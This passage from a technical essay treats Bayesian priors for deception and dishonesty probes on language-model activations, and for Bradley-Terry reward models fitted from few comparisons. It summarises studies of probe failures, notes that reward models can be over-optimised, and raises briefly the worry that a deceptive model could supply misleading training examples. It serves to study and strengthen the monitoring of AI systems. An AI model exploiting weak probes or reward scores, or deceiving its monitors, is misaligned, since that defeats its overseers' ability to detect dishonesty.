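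Separation is practically certain in that situation, and it remains likely in far larger samples. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a plane is more likely than not to split randomly labelled points perfectly until there are about two points per coefficient. With 4,096 activations and an intercept, that threshold is about 8,200 examples. Real labels are somewhat related to the activations, so separation persists in even larger samples.

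The prior therefore determines a great deal. Under the normal prior that an L2 penalty implies, with standard deviation σ, the coefficients at the posterior mode satisfy

β = σ² Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the list of activations for example i, yᵢ is 1 if the example is dishonest and 0 if it is honest, and pᵢ is the fitted probability of dishonesty. The probe is thus a weighted sum of the labelled examples' own activations, and each example's weight is the error in its fitted probability. A prior centred on zero limits the size of the coefficients. It contains no information about where in the activations dishonesty might show up.

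### Many weak priors make a strong one

A prior that looks weak for one coefficient can be extreme when applied to thousands of them together. Even in one regression of students' grades on only 26 predictors, the usual weak prior on each coefficient implies a strong expectation that the predictors together explain most of the variation in grades, and that expectation carries over into the posterior.

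An evaluator choosing a prior for a probe should check the log-odds it implies for a whole transcript, Σ βⱼxⱼ. If the coefficients have independent normal priors with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the log-odds is σ times the length of x (the square root of the sum of the squared activations). When the activations are standardised to a standard deviation of 1, a typical transcript's squared length is about equal to the number of activations. With 4,096 activations the length is about 64, so setting σ to 1 gives log-odds with a standard deviation of about 64. Before the probe is fitted to any labels, 94% of its predicted probabilities are then below 1% or above 99%.

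| Number of standardised inputs | Standard deviation of the log-odds, if each coefficient has a normal prior with scale 1 | Prior probability of a prediction below 1% or above 99% | Normal scale that brings the log-odds down to 2.5 | The same as C in scikit-learn | Cauchy scale that does so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | under 0.001% | 2.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 26 | 5.1 | 37% | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.096 |
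| 2,048 | 45 | 92% | 0.055 | 0.0031 | 0.0012 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 94% | 0.039 | 0.0015 | 0.00061 |
| 8,192 | 91 | 96% | 0.028 | 0.00076 | 0.00031 |

To get log-odds with a standard deviation of 2.5 from 4,096 activations, each coefficient needs a prior standard deviation of 2.5/√4,096, or about 0.039. The matching value of scikit-learn's C is the square of that, about 0.0015, which is about 650 times smaller than the default of 1.

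Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) consider a linear regression with many coefficients, an independent standard normal prior on each and a single data point. The posterior concentrates in a thin shell around the surface of a sphere, entirely because of the prior. With 4,096 coefficients, these priors imply that the coefficient vector has a length of 64, give or take 0.7, even though each prior on its own only loosely favours values between −2 and 2.

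The Cauchy default of 2008 does worse here because the scales of independent Cauchy variables add up when the variables are summed, whereas the standard deviation of a sum of independent normal variables grows only with the square root of their number. The default scale of 2.5 applies to inputs with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it becomes 1.25 for standardised activations. If a transcript's 4,096 activations are each one standard deviation from their mean, its log-odds have a Cauchy scale of 1.25 × 4,096, or 5,120, and the prior probability of a prediction between 1% and 99% is about 0.06%. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt warn against giving too many parameters heavy tails for this reason. They advise that the heavier the tail on one part of a model, the less ambitious the rest can be.

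Evaluators can set the prior's scale without labels by running the model on a few hundred ordinary transcripts, centring the activations and dividing 2.5 by the typical length of x. This also works for unstandardised activations, where a given C could correspond to almost any prior standard deviation for the log-odds. *Telling FIBS* uses a variant for its linear probes, dividing the activations by their root-mean-square length over 512 training examples. A typical x then has length 1, so the coefficients and the log-odds have the same prior standard deviation, and C = 6.25 sets it to 2.5 whatever the size of the model.

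The figure of 2.5 is a judgement. Larger log-odds could be appropriate for a good probe if the model represents the concept very cleanly. That question belongs with the justification of the plausible range.

### What one labelled example does to the fit

Suppose the evaluator has one dishonest transcript, and its activations are orthogonal to those of every other labelled transcript, so that the other labels have no effect on its fitted value. Leave out the intercept. The fitted log-odds η of the dishonest transcript then solve

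η = V / (1 + e^η),

where V is the prior variance of the log-odds. With a scale of 1 on each of 4,096 coefficients, V is 4,096, η is 6.45 and the fitted probability of dishonesty is 0.998. With a scale of 0.039, V is 6.25, η is 1.32 and the probability is 0.79. One label has produced near-certainty in the first case, and the only reason is that the prior found near-certainty unremarkable.

The difference matters more for a new transcript. If its activation vector has the same length as the labelled transcript's and a cosine similarity of 0.5 with it, its log-odds at the posterior mode are half of η. That gives a 96% chance of dishonesty under the wide prior and 66% under the narrow one. Averaging over the posterior instead gives 67% and 61%.

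Averaging lowers the wide prior's prediction from 96% to 67%, a far larger drop than the one point it produced with twelve transcripts and a single feature. Much of the new transcript lies in directions about which the labelled example carries no information. Under the wide prior, the contribution of those directions to the transcript's log-odds has a standard deviation of 55, but the posterior mode sets it to zero. Under the narrow prior the standard deviation is only 2.2, so the mode is a tolerable summary. Standard software reports the mode, so evaluators who fit a probe with C = 1 on standardised activations and read its output as a probability are exposed to this error.

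### Probabilities and rankings

Many evaluators use the probe's output only to decide which transcripts a human should look at first, not as a probability. They judge the probe by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen dishonest transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Multiplying all the coefficients by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't change the AUC.

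Changing σ also rotates the probe somewhat. Under a very narrow prior, all examples in a class have almost the same fitted probability and get equal weight, so the probe points along the difference between the average dishonest and average honest activations. Under a very wide prior on separated data, the examples that are easy to classify have errors close to zero, so those nearest the boundary largely determine the fit. The probe then approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes. These two directions would coincide if the labelled examples were mutually orthogonal and of equal length, the classes were the same size, and the probe had no intercept. In that case, changing σ would not affect the ranking. Real activations are correlated, so changing σ usually affects the ranking to some extent.

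*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) fitted a logistic-regression truth probe on Gemma 2 9B with the regularisation parameter C set to 0.01, 0.1, 1 and infinity. Training accuracy was between 98% and 100% at every setting, but the features with the largest weights changed greatly with C. The paper left this probe out of its main analysis because "the features the probe relies on" had no definite meaning without an arbitrary choice of penalty. Training accuracy is a weak guide to how the four probes would rank new transcripts, but the changing weights suggest that anyone interpreting a probe's coefficients should worry about the prior even if the classifications look stable.

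The same distinction applies to alarm thresholds. If an evaluator flags every transcript with a predicted probability above 90%, the results depend heavily on σ. If the evaluator instead flags every transcript that scores higher than 99% of ordinary benign transcripts, σ affects the results only through the ranking. Setting this second threshold requires no dishonest examples, although estimating the share of dishonest transcripts it catches does. A poorly scaled prior may therefore do little damage if the probe is used only to order a review queue, but the scale has to be right if the evaluator intends to weigh the harm of a missed case against the effort of a review, or to add up probabilities to estimate how common dishonesty is.

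### Penalties in published probes

Papers on safety probes rarely discuss the penalty as an assumption about plausible coefficients, and the penalties they report are hard to compare. Natarajan and colleagues, who trained deception probes on standardised activations from Gemma 2 9B, found that an L2 constant of λ = 1 worked best. If the software sums the loss over the examples, λ = 1 means a prior standard deviation of 1 on each of the probe's 3,584 coefficients. The log-odds then have a standard deviation of 60, which is far too wide to be plausible as a statement about probabilities. If the software instead averages the loss over 400 examples (about 200 facts, each under an honest and a dishonest instruction), the same λ means a standard deviation of 0.05 on each coefficient and 3 on the log-odds, which is close to the weakly informative range.

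Probes trained by gradient descent usually have weight decay instead, which pulls the coefficients towards zero at every step. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained monitoring probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations with a weight decay of 0.001. If the decay acts as an ordinary L2 penalty on an averaged loss, the implied prior variance is 1/(decay × number of examples), so the coefficients' prior standard deviation is 10 with 10 examples and 1.3 with 590. A fixed weight decay therefore gives the weakest prior when labels are scarce, which is when the probe needs a stronger one.

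*Latent Undertow* (2026), on how typos affect probes, trains its linear probes on standardised activations with a weight decay of 0.003. Like Checkervarty, it stops training once performance on held-out data stops improving. Early stopping also keeps coefficients from growing, but it doesn't correspond exactly to any prior. The equivalence between weight decay and a prior also fails for the popular AdamW optimiser, whose form of weight decay, as *Telling FIBS* notes, is not the same as an L2 penalty.

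With enough labels, a probe may not need a prior. *Telling FIBS* adds no L2 term, and its grid search on about 153,000 labelled rows selected zero weight decay over 0.1 for all four of its probe designs. With plentiful data, an analyst can also estimate the prior's scale. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) did this for Bayesian linear models that predict each layer's activations from the previous layer's, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions. Features from these linear models detected a language model's wrong answers slightly better than the raw activations did, with an AUC of 0.8119 against 0.8112 on Llama-3.1-8B.

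No published study appears to have tested statisticians' recommended weakly informative priors on a safety probe with few labels. The case for scaling the prior to the number of activations rests on the arithmetic above and experience with smaller regressions. A direct test would take little compute. One could draw many small training sets from a large labelled collection, fit a probe to each with C = 1 and again with the dimension-adjusted value, and compare the AUC and a score that penalises overconfident probabilities.

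### One positive against 1,750 negatives

The closest existing experiment is by Tyagi and Heimersheim, whose probes had between one and ten positive examples in the hardest conditions. In this 2025 workshop study, they used models that are now old and investigated instead whether an evaluator with few positives should use a similar number of negatives or all the negatives available.

They tried two tasks. In the first, probes on Gemma-2-9b classified emails as spam, with 1,750 legitimate emails as negatives. In the second, probes on Llama-3.3-70B detected dishonest answers on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict beliefs it has expressed, with 340 honest answers as negatives. They kept only cases in which the model knew the right answer, so that the probe would not learn to detect ignorance instead of dishonesty.

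With one to ten positives, training on all the negatives instead of a balanced set raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. It also raised the share of positives caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 0.093 on spam and 0.034 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUC gains fell to 0.000 and 0.007.

One likely reason is that extra negatives give a better estimate of what ordinary activations look like. The error variance in the difference between two class averages is proportional to 1/k + 1/m for k positives and m negatives. That sum is 2 with one of each. With one positive and 1,750 negatives it is almost exactly 1, and adding more negatives can't take it below 1 because the remaining error comes from the single positive.

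The gains didn't clearly transfer when Tyagi and Heimersheim applied the spam probes to text messages. With one to ten positives, the extra negatives raised the AUC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught by 0.031. With 50 to 150 positives, they lowered the AUC by 0.011 and the share caught by 0.059. This may be because the probes learned in detail what legitimate company email looks like but learned less about messages in general.

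The main results use C = 1. On the spam task, C was also varied from 0.001 to 10,000 (prior standard deviations from 0.03 to 100), and the probes were compared by AUC and by the share of positives caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. Both measures depend only on how a probe ranks examples, so this comparison tests the probe's direction but not its calibration. A second set of results uses C chosen by cross-validation. The tuning examples came from a separate balanced pool, which an evaluator with only three real cases would not have, and were not counted in the stated number of positives.

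### What balanced class weights do to the prior

Tyagi and Heimersheim weighted the classes equally, using scikit-learn's "balanced" option. This option multiplies each example's log-likelihood by n/(2n_c), where n is the number of examples and n_c is the number in that example's class. With one positive and 1,750 negatives, the positive gets a weight of 875.5 and each negative a weight of about 0.5.

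Balanced weights leave the prior unchanged but weaken it relative to the positive example. The one positive counts as 875.5 independent, identical observations. For that example, this has the same effect as multiplying the prior variance by 875.5, or the prior standard deviation by about 30. In the orthogonal example above, a scale of 0.039, chosen to give a fitted probability of 0.79, would give 0.999 with balanced weights. Getting back to 0.79 would require a C of about 0.0000017.

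There are three separate consequences:

- The fitted probabilities refer to an imaginary population in which half of all transcripts are dishonest. As with the twelve transcripts, the evaluator has to correct the log-odds for the real share. If that share is one in 1,751, this means subtracting about 7.5.
- Any interval computed from the weighted likelihood is far too narrow, because the evaluator has one positive and the calculation uses hundreds.
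- The ranking may hardly change. With an unpenalised intercept, weighted and unweighted fits point in the same direction when the prior is very narrow, namely along the difference between the class averages. The weighted coefficients are merely about 438 times as large. On separated data the two fits also converge to the same direction as the prior becomes very wide. They differ only in between.

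Balanced weights are thus reasonable for a probe that only ranks transcripts. For probabilities, an unweighted fit is safer, with a wide prior on the intercept centred on a plausible failure rate, so that the intercept can account for how rare positives are. But the "liblinear" solver, which Tyagi and Heimersheim used, also penalises the intercept. When positives are rare, this pulls an unweighted fit's predictions towards 50%.

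### Synthetic positives as a prior

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write additional spam emails from the one to ten real ones. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives this way worked best, raising the AUC by 0.026 and the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 0.104. Doubling the number of real positives would have helped roughly as much. Averaged over all 13 probe designs, tripling was best. Performance fell at ten or twenty times the original number, especially for probes that started from very few real emails. Some generated emails were near-copies of one another, and the probes had probably begun to learn the generator's style.

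The synthetic emails are pseudo-observations, like the two artificial records that produce a log-F prior. A log-F prior pulls a coefficient towards zero, but synthetic spam pulls the probe towards the kind of spam a language model generates, so it acts as an informative prior. The number of synthetic examples sets the prior's strength. When they expand the sample to twenty times its original size, it contains 19 synthetic emails for each real one.

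An evaluator could generate many varied examples and give each a fractional weight, so that together they never outweigh the real ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim didn't try this. The weighting would limit the damage from a poor generator, but it wouldn't help if all the generated examples were wrong in the same way. Tyagi and Heimersheim raise that worry for misalignment, because if a deceptive model is the only system able to imitate one, the quality of its examples would be hard to check.

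### Sparse priors

The dimension-adjusted normal prior makes every coefficient small. If a few activations carried nearly all the information, it would shrink exactly those too much. The horseshoe prior is designed for that situation. In the regularised version that Juho Piironen and Aki Vehtari proposed in 2017, coefficient j has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ²λ̃ⱼ², where

λ̃ⱼ² = c²λⱼ² / (c² + τ²λⱼ²).

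The global scale τ is small and pulls every coefficient towards zero. Each λⱼ has a half-Cauchy distribution (the positive half of a Cauchy), so a few are very large and their coefficients largely avoid this pull. The constant c still limits the size of these coefficients, because a coefficient with a very large λⱼ ends up with a normal prior of standard deviation c.

The analyst sets τ from a guess about how many inputs matter. For a balanced logistic regression with n examples, D inputs and a guess of p₀ relevant ones, Piironen and Vehtari's rule gives a scale for τ of roughly

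p₀/(D − p₀) × 2/√n.

This is about 0.002 with 20 labels and 20 relevant activations out of 4,096. In the grades regression, a horseshoe prior and a normal prior scaled to the number of predictors are both alternatives to the weak default.

It is doubtful that raw activations suit a horseshoe prior. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a deception probe, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process until they found no more directions. They found about 20 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in a 14-billion-parameter one. These are few compared with the thousands of activation dimensions, but each direction mixes many activations, whereas the horseshoe assumes that few individual activations matter. Rotating the activation space therefore changes the result under a horseshoe prior, but not under a normal prior with equal scales.

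Sparse priors make more sense for the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Tyagi and Heimersheim expected only a small number of these features to be relevant, so they fitted their probes with an L1 penalty, which gives the posterior mode under a Laplace prior. They first kept the 1,024 features whose averages differed most between the two classes. When there is only one positive example, it has already been used to select the features, and a prior on the 1,024 coefficients can't account for that.

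The horseshoe is also hard to use in practice. Its density is infinite at zero, so the posterior mode is useless and the analyst has to sample from the full posterior. With thousands of coefficients and 20 labels, sampling is slow, and many different sets of features will fit the labels equally well.

### Priors on predictions

An evaluator can put the prior directly on the probe's predictions instead of choosing a scale for each coefficient. A normal prior on the coefficients already implies a prior on the predictions, because it makes the log-odds of any group of transcripts jointly normal, with covariance σ²(x·x′) between transcripts with activations x and x′. Statisticians call such a prior on functions a Gaussian process. Fitting a probe to 20 labels this way takes a 20-by-20 matrix, whatever the number of activations.

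Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, applied the idea to image models. They give the probability of a positive label for any single input a Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior, which is equivalent to pseudo-observations of a tenth of a success and a tenth of a failure. They assume that most images clearly either show the concept or do not, so the prior puts 64% of its probability below 1% or above 99%. They point out that this is more informative than a uniform prior. Their method also divides out the length of the activations, so that every input has the same prior whatever the number of dimensions.

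Each label then counts as five observations. For an image identical to a labelled positive, the distribution nominally becomes Beta(5.1, 0.1), whose mean is 98%. A uniform prior would give 86%.

The prior the method uses is milder than its name suggests. To make the calculation tractable, Wang and colleagues replace the Beta distribution with an approximation in which the log-odds are normal with a variance of 2 log(1 + 1/0.1), or 4.8. The standard deviation is 2.2, which is close, almost by accident, to the range of 2.5 on the log-odds scale. Only about 4% of the probability lies below 1% or above 99%.

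The Gaussian process probes ranked images about as well as ordinary linear probes, and both could detect colours from as few as ten labelled images, but their probabilities differed. Wang and colleagues relabelled a random half of the positive images as negative, so that the correct probability for such images was 50%. An ensemble of 100 logistic regressions on resampled data gave extreme probabilities with eight or more labels. The Gaussian process probes' predictions centred on 50% once they had enough labels to be confident. This is the best available evidence that a sensible prior on predictions improves a probe's calibration while leaving its ranking much the same, though it comes from 2023 image classifiers and concepts such as "warm-coloured floor".

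### What the labels have to supply

How few labels are enough depends mostly on the concept. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 32 to a million labels and 20 models. On several public safety datasets, 32 labels already brought a simple probe close to its ceiling, often because the words alone gave the label away. They therefore built harder datasets from pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label, such as a true and a false statement about which army someone served in. For true and false statements and the Qwen2.5 models, the error of a probe that reads every layer and token follows

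E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B/(B + D√N),

where error is 1 minus the AUC, N is the model's size in billions of parameters, D is the number of labels, E(N) = 0.15 N^(−0.22) is the lowest error the probe can reach, and B is 3,400.

For the 72-billion-parameter model, this gives an AUC of about 0.53 with 32 labels and 0.82 with 1,000. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, needs about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best performance, while the largest needs 240. Simpler probes that use only the last token need fewer labels, and Tyagi and Heimersheim likewise found that larger models usually needed fewer positives. An evaluator with ten labels on a task this subtle would still rank transcripts almost at random. At best, a zero-centred prior would keep the probe's predictions close to 50%, which would reflect how poorly it separates the classes.

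The choice of examples to label matters as well as the number. Checkervarty compared probes for high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instructions. The median number of synthetic examples needed to get half of the achievable improvement was 22 for the first two concepts and 164 for the third. For any single kind of conversation, though, 7 to 11 examples of that kind were enough for all three concepts. Instruction-following needed more examples overall because one kind of conversation was a poorer substitute for another. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation had an AUC of 0.98 on the others, compared with 0.80 for instruction-following, because an unjustified refusal and an embellished summary have little in common. These results probably overstate how well a probe with ten labels would perform, since Checkervarty used 290 to 1,908 further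 labelled examples to decide when to stop training.

Deception may resemble instruction-following in this respect. Natarajan and colleagues tested a probe built on instructions telling the model to pretend to be honest or deceptive, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used in 2025. The original probe had scored above 0.96 on concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. On one part of MASK, the new probe had an AUC of 0.374, so more often than not it gave honest answers higher deception scores than dishonest ones. Shrinking its coefficients would not change that AUC. A probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697.

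An evaluator with a few verified cases and an older probe for a related kind of deception could centre the prior on the older probe's coefficients instead of on zero. The prior would then contain a direction as well as a size, and someone might dispute that added information. With one or two verified cases, the new probe would stay close to the older one, and further cases would pull it towards the behaviour the evaluator had seen.

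## Fitting a reward model from few comparisons

Unlike a probe, which learns from labels on single transcripts, a reward model usually learns from comparisons, in which someone reads two responses to the same prompt and records which is better. Each comparison carries at most one bit of information, so a reward model fitted to a few dozen of them depends heavily on the prior.

### The Bradley-Terry model as a logistic regression

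The Bradley-Terry model gives every item i a score sᵢ and sets the probability that item i beats item j to

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

In the Bradley–Terry model, an item whose score is 1 higher than another's has a 73% chance of winning a comparison between them. A lead of 2.5 gives it a 92% chance, and a lead of 5 gives it 99.3%. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model is a logistic regression. Each comparison is a row of data with a 1 for one item, a −1 for the other and a 0 for all the rest. The scores are the coefficients, and there is no intercept. The model can't represent circular preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors, whatever prior is used.

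Giving each item its own score makes sense when the same items are compared repeatedly, for example when people rank 20 chatbots. Preference data for reward models often contain only two responses to each prompt, compared once. A separate score for each response would then rest on a single comparison and would not help score new responses. A reward model therefore scores every response with the same function. Typically, a language model processes the prompt and response, and the score is a weighted sum of its last-layer activations. If h_A and h_B are the activations for responses A and B, and w is the vector of weights, the log-odds that A is preferred to B are w·(h_A − h_B). An evaluator who trains only w is fitting a linear probe to differences in activations.

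### Ford's condition

In 1957 L. R. Ford worked out when maximum likelihood gives finite Bradley-Terry scores. According to Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, it must be impossible to split the items into two groups such that one group won every comparison between them. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other item. The condition fails if any item is undefeated or has never won, or if the items split into two groups that have never been compared with each other.

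This happens for the same reason as separation in any logistic regression. If one group won every comparison against the other, raising all the winning group's scores by the same amount improves the predictions between the groups and leaves those within each group unchanged. The likelihood therefore keeps rising as the gap between the groups' scores grows.

Small data sets often fail this test. Suppose evaluators compare every pair among four equally good responses once, so that each of the six results is a coin flip. The data then fail the test 62.5% of the time. With six responses and 15 comparisons, they still fail 32% of the time. Real differences in quality make upsets rarer, so the data fail more often. The same problem occurs in sports leagues, which have far more data. In *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014), Yan gives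 the example of the 2008 American football season, in which each of 32 teams met only 13 others and the Detroit Lions won no games.

In another, smaller example from Yan, item 1 beat item 2 in two comparisons out of three, and item 4 beat item 3 in two out of three. The only comparison between the pairs was one that item 1 won against item 4. Maximum likelihood then gives item 2 a 100% chance of beating item 4, although nobody ever compared them. Butler and Whelan provide an algorithm for finding such cases before fitting a model. The fitted probability that item i beats item j is strictly between 0 and 1 if chains of wins run both ways between them, and 1 if they run only from i to j. If there is no chain either way, the data don't determine the probability.

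If a reward model with shared weights has more activations than comparisons, some choice of the weights w almost always gives the winner the higher score in every comparison, just as for probes.

### Optimising against an unbounded score

Developers use reward models to pick the best of several responses, or to train a system to produce responses with high scores. Both procedures favour the responses with the highest scores, including those that score highly by chance.

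Suppose one response has won its only comparison and another has won 95 out of 100, all against average opponents with a score of 0. Maximum likelihood gives the first response an infinite score and the second a score of 2.94, so the optimiser picks the response we know almost nothing about. Adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to each record changes the scores to 0.69 and 2.77, which more sensibly ranks the response with 95 wins higher.

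Developers usually penalise a system for drifting from its original behaviour during training. In the standard version, training maximises the expected score minus k times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution over responses is from the old one. The best solution multiplies the original odds of producing A instead of B by e^((s_A − s_B)/k). With k = 0.5, a lead of ln 6 for A's score over B's multiplies the odds by 36, and a lead of ln 11 multiplies them by 121. If the lead is infinite, the penalty offers no protection, because the system stops producing B altogether however large k is.

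In practice a neural reward model's scores stay finite because training stops, so their size depends partly on the number of training steps, much as the coefficient for the 1964 election did. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) link the drift of fitted preference probabilities towards 1 to over-optimisation, which they call a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models. A prior can limit this drift, but a finite score can still be wrong, and a system can still exploit it.

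### Five wins out of five

If response A beats response B in all five comparisons, and d is A's score minus B's, the likelihood is [1/(1 + e^(−d))]⁵. This always increases with d, so the maximum likelihood estimate of d is infinite.

Adding a imaginary wins and a imaginary losses to the record gives odds of (5 + a) to a. One of each gives d = ln 6, and half of each gives d = ln 11. With a normal prior on d that has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the posterior mode solves

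d/σ² = 5 / (1 + e^d).

| Method | Score difference | Chance that A beats B | Same, after 50 wins out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prior on the difference, scale 1 | 1.18 | 76% | 94% |
| One imaginary win and one loss between A and B | 1.79 | 86% | 98% |
| One imaginary win and one loss for each response against an average opponent | 2.20 | 90% | 98% |
| Half an imaginary win and half a loss between A and B | 2.40 | 92% | 99% |
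| Normal prior on the difference, scale 2.5 | 2.46 | 92% | 99% |
| Normal prior on each score, scale 2.5 | 2.99 | 95% | 99% |
| Maximum likelihood | infinite | 100% | 100% |

Adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss is equivalent to using a uniform prior, which treats every win probability as equally likely beforehand. Adding half a win and half a loss gives the Jeffreys prior. All the finite estimates are defensible because five comparisons provide little evidence. Under the uniform prior, the posterior puts 95% of its probability on win rates between 54% and 99.6%.

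The narrowest normal prior looks harder to defend after 50 straight wins. If A had a 94% chance of winning each comparison, it would win all 50 only about one time in 22.

These calculations also assume that the five judgements are independent. Five labels from the same annotator, or from the same language model acting as a judge, may provide little more information than one label, in which case the evaluator should count them as fewer than five.

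### Imaginary games

The average opponent in the table comes from Newman's *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022). Newman assumes that an item's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. This gives each score a logistic prior, which is equivalent to adding one fictitious win and one fictitious loss against an opponent with a score of 0. Every item has then beaten and lost to the same opponent, so Ford's condition always holds.

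To fit the scores, write πᵢ for e^(sᵢ) and repeat the following update until the values settle:

πᵢ = (1 + wins of i) / (2/(πᵢ + 1) + Σ nᵢⱼ/(πᵢ + πⱼ)),

where nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j. In the five-wins example, π is 3 for A and 1/3 for B. Substituting these values for A gives 6/(0.5 + 1.5) = 3, as it should. The odds that A beats B are 3 divided by 1/3, or 9 to 1. Newman also derives a different update that reaches the same answer in fewer steps.

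*Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) compares two ways of adding imaginary results. Pseudo-games give every pair of items δ wins for each item against the other. A phantom player has a fixed score of 0, and every real item gets one win and one loss against it, each with weight ρ. With ρ = 1, the phantom player method is Newman's prior. Both methods run in ordinary logistic regression software.

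Glickman suggests choosing δ by asking a question that people can answer without knowing any statistics. If A has beaten B once and nothing else is known, how likely is A to win again? If the answer is q, then

δ = (1 − q)/(2q − 1).

An answer of two-thirds gives δ = 1, 75% gives δ = 0.5, and 99% gives δ = 1/98. Most people would hesitate to call 99% reasonable after one comparison, so a very weak prior is easy to spot.

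Adding pseudo-games between every pair can change the ranking. In Yan's four-item example, the order from best to worst is 1, 2, 4, 3 with 0.1 imaginary wins each way, but 1, 4, 2, 3 with 0.5. Strong shrinkage pushes the ranking towards wins minus losses, which ignores the quality of the opposition. Item 4 has two wins and two losses, and item 2 has one win and two losses, so item 4 moves ahead even though item 2's losses were to the best item. Ridge penalties and phantom players have the same effect if they are strong enough.

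Yan's remedy is to add imaginary wins only to pairs that someone compared. With ε wins each way, e^(s₂ − s₁) is (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) and e^(s₄ − s₁) is ε/(1 + ε). The first is larger for every ε, so item 2 always stays ahead of item 4. The gaps between scores are much less stable. Item 1's chance of beating item 4 falls from 99% with ε = 0.01 to 60% with ε = 2. So a stable ranking is not evidence that the scores are safe to optimise.

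The remedy also requires a chain of comparisons, whatever their results, linking any two items. If the items fall into separate groups, a phantom player still produces scores for all of them by treating each group as centred on the same opponent. That is a substantial assumption when each prompt has its own responses, because the best response to one prompt may be worse than the worst response to another.

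### Letting the data set the strength

A ridge (L2) penalty, λΣsᵢ², is equivalent to a normal prior with standard deviation 1/√(2λ) on each score. Glickman shows that, for scores near zero, pseudo-games among J items act much like a ridge penalty with λ ≈ δJ/4, and a phantom player acts much like one with λ ≈ ρ/4. For a phantom player with ρ = 1, the matching normal prior has a standard deviation of 1.4. The phantom player's penalty and the matching ridge penalty diverge for large scores, because the first grows roughly in proportion to the score and the second in proportion to its square. With ρ = 1 and a score of 5, the phantom player's penalty is 3.6 and the ridge penalty is 6.25.

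Glickman fitted all three to the 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball season and chose their strengths by ten-fold cross-validation. This gave a δ of 1.26 and a ρ of 40, the latter adding 80 imaginary games to each team's 162 real ones. By the approximations above, both correspond to a normal prior with a standard deviation of about 0.22 or 0.23. Maximum likelihood gives Milwaukee, the strongest team, a 79.7% chance of beating Colorado, the weakest. The phantom player lowers this to 70.8%, and ridge and pseudo-games give results within about two percentage points of that.

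The agreement is reassuring, but baseball is an easy case because every team played often and Ford's condition held, so maximum likelihood already gave finite scores. The selected scale also reflects how evenly matched baseball teams are, so it is a poor choice for responses that range from excellent to dangerous.

In 2024, Varin and Firth proposed another way to tune the ridge penalty, using empirical Bayes. This method chooses the prior width that makes the observed results most probable, after averaging over all the scores the prior allows. That average is hard to compute with many items, so they use a composite likelihood, which replaces the full calculation with a product of simpler ones on small parts of the data.

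Empirical Bayes works when there are enough items to show how much scores typically vary, but it fails on the five-wins example. The probability of five straight wins for A is 1 in 32 when the prior on the difference has zero width, and it rises toward one-half as the prior widens. Empirical Bayes would therefore choose an infinitely wide prior, which is equivalent to maximum likelihood. Cross-validation fails in the same way, because a model that predicts a certain win for A does best on every held-out comparison. Glickman warns that tuning may be unstable on small or highly separated data sets and recommends expert judgement or a specified prior there. This is a strong reason to state a plausible range in advance when comparisons are few.

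### Where to centre the prior

Adding 10 to every score leaves every win probability unchanged, so comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Maximum likelihood needs an extra rule to set their overall level, usually that the scores sum to zero or that a chosen reference item has a score of zero. A ridge penalty or a phantom player makes the rule unnecessary by pulling each score towards a fixed value. Pseudo-games depend only on score differences, so they still need the rule.

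If all items have the same prior, its centre has no effect on predictions, because moving it from 0 to 10 adds 10 to every score. The centre matters when one item is a fixed reference. Suppose B is the current system's answer, with a score fixed at 0, and A's score has a normal prior centred on 0 with a scale of 2.5. The posterior mode for A's lead is 2.46. If both scores instead have that prior, the difference between them has a scale of 2.5 × √2, or about 3.5, and the lead becomes 2.99. An evaluator who has a plausible range for differences should therefore divide its scale by √2 before applying it to individual scores.

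A zero-centred prior on the difference treats A and B symmetrically, which is reasonable unless something other than quality favours one of them. Butler and Whelan discuss taste tests in which the sample that people try first has an advantage. Judges of AI responses may also favour a response because of its position. The evaluator can add an intercept for the order of presentation, with its own prior, instead of letting this bias affect the scores.

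In a reward model, anything that depends only on the prompt cancels out when two responses to that prompt are compared, so these comparisons can't determine whether a score of 3 on one prompt is better than a score of 2 on another. A prior on the weights will select one set of scores, but an evaluator who applies a single threshold across prompts is relying on that choice and on the shape of the reward function.

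### Priors on a reward model's outputs

When a reward model is a table of scores, each score is a coefficient, so a prior on scores is a prior on coefficients. For a neural reward model, the evaluator has to choose between a prior on the weights and a prior on the outputs (scores or preference probabilities). Plausible outputs are usually much easier to specify than plausible weights.

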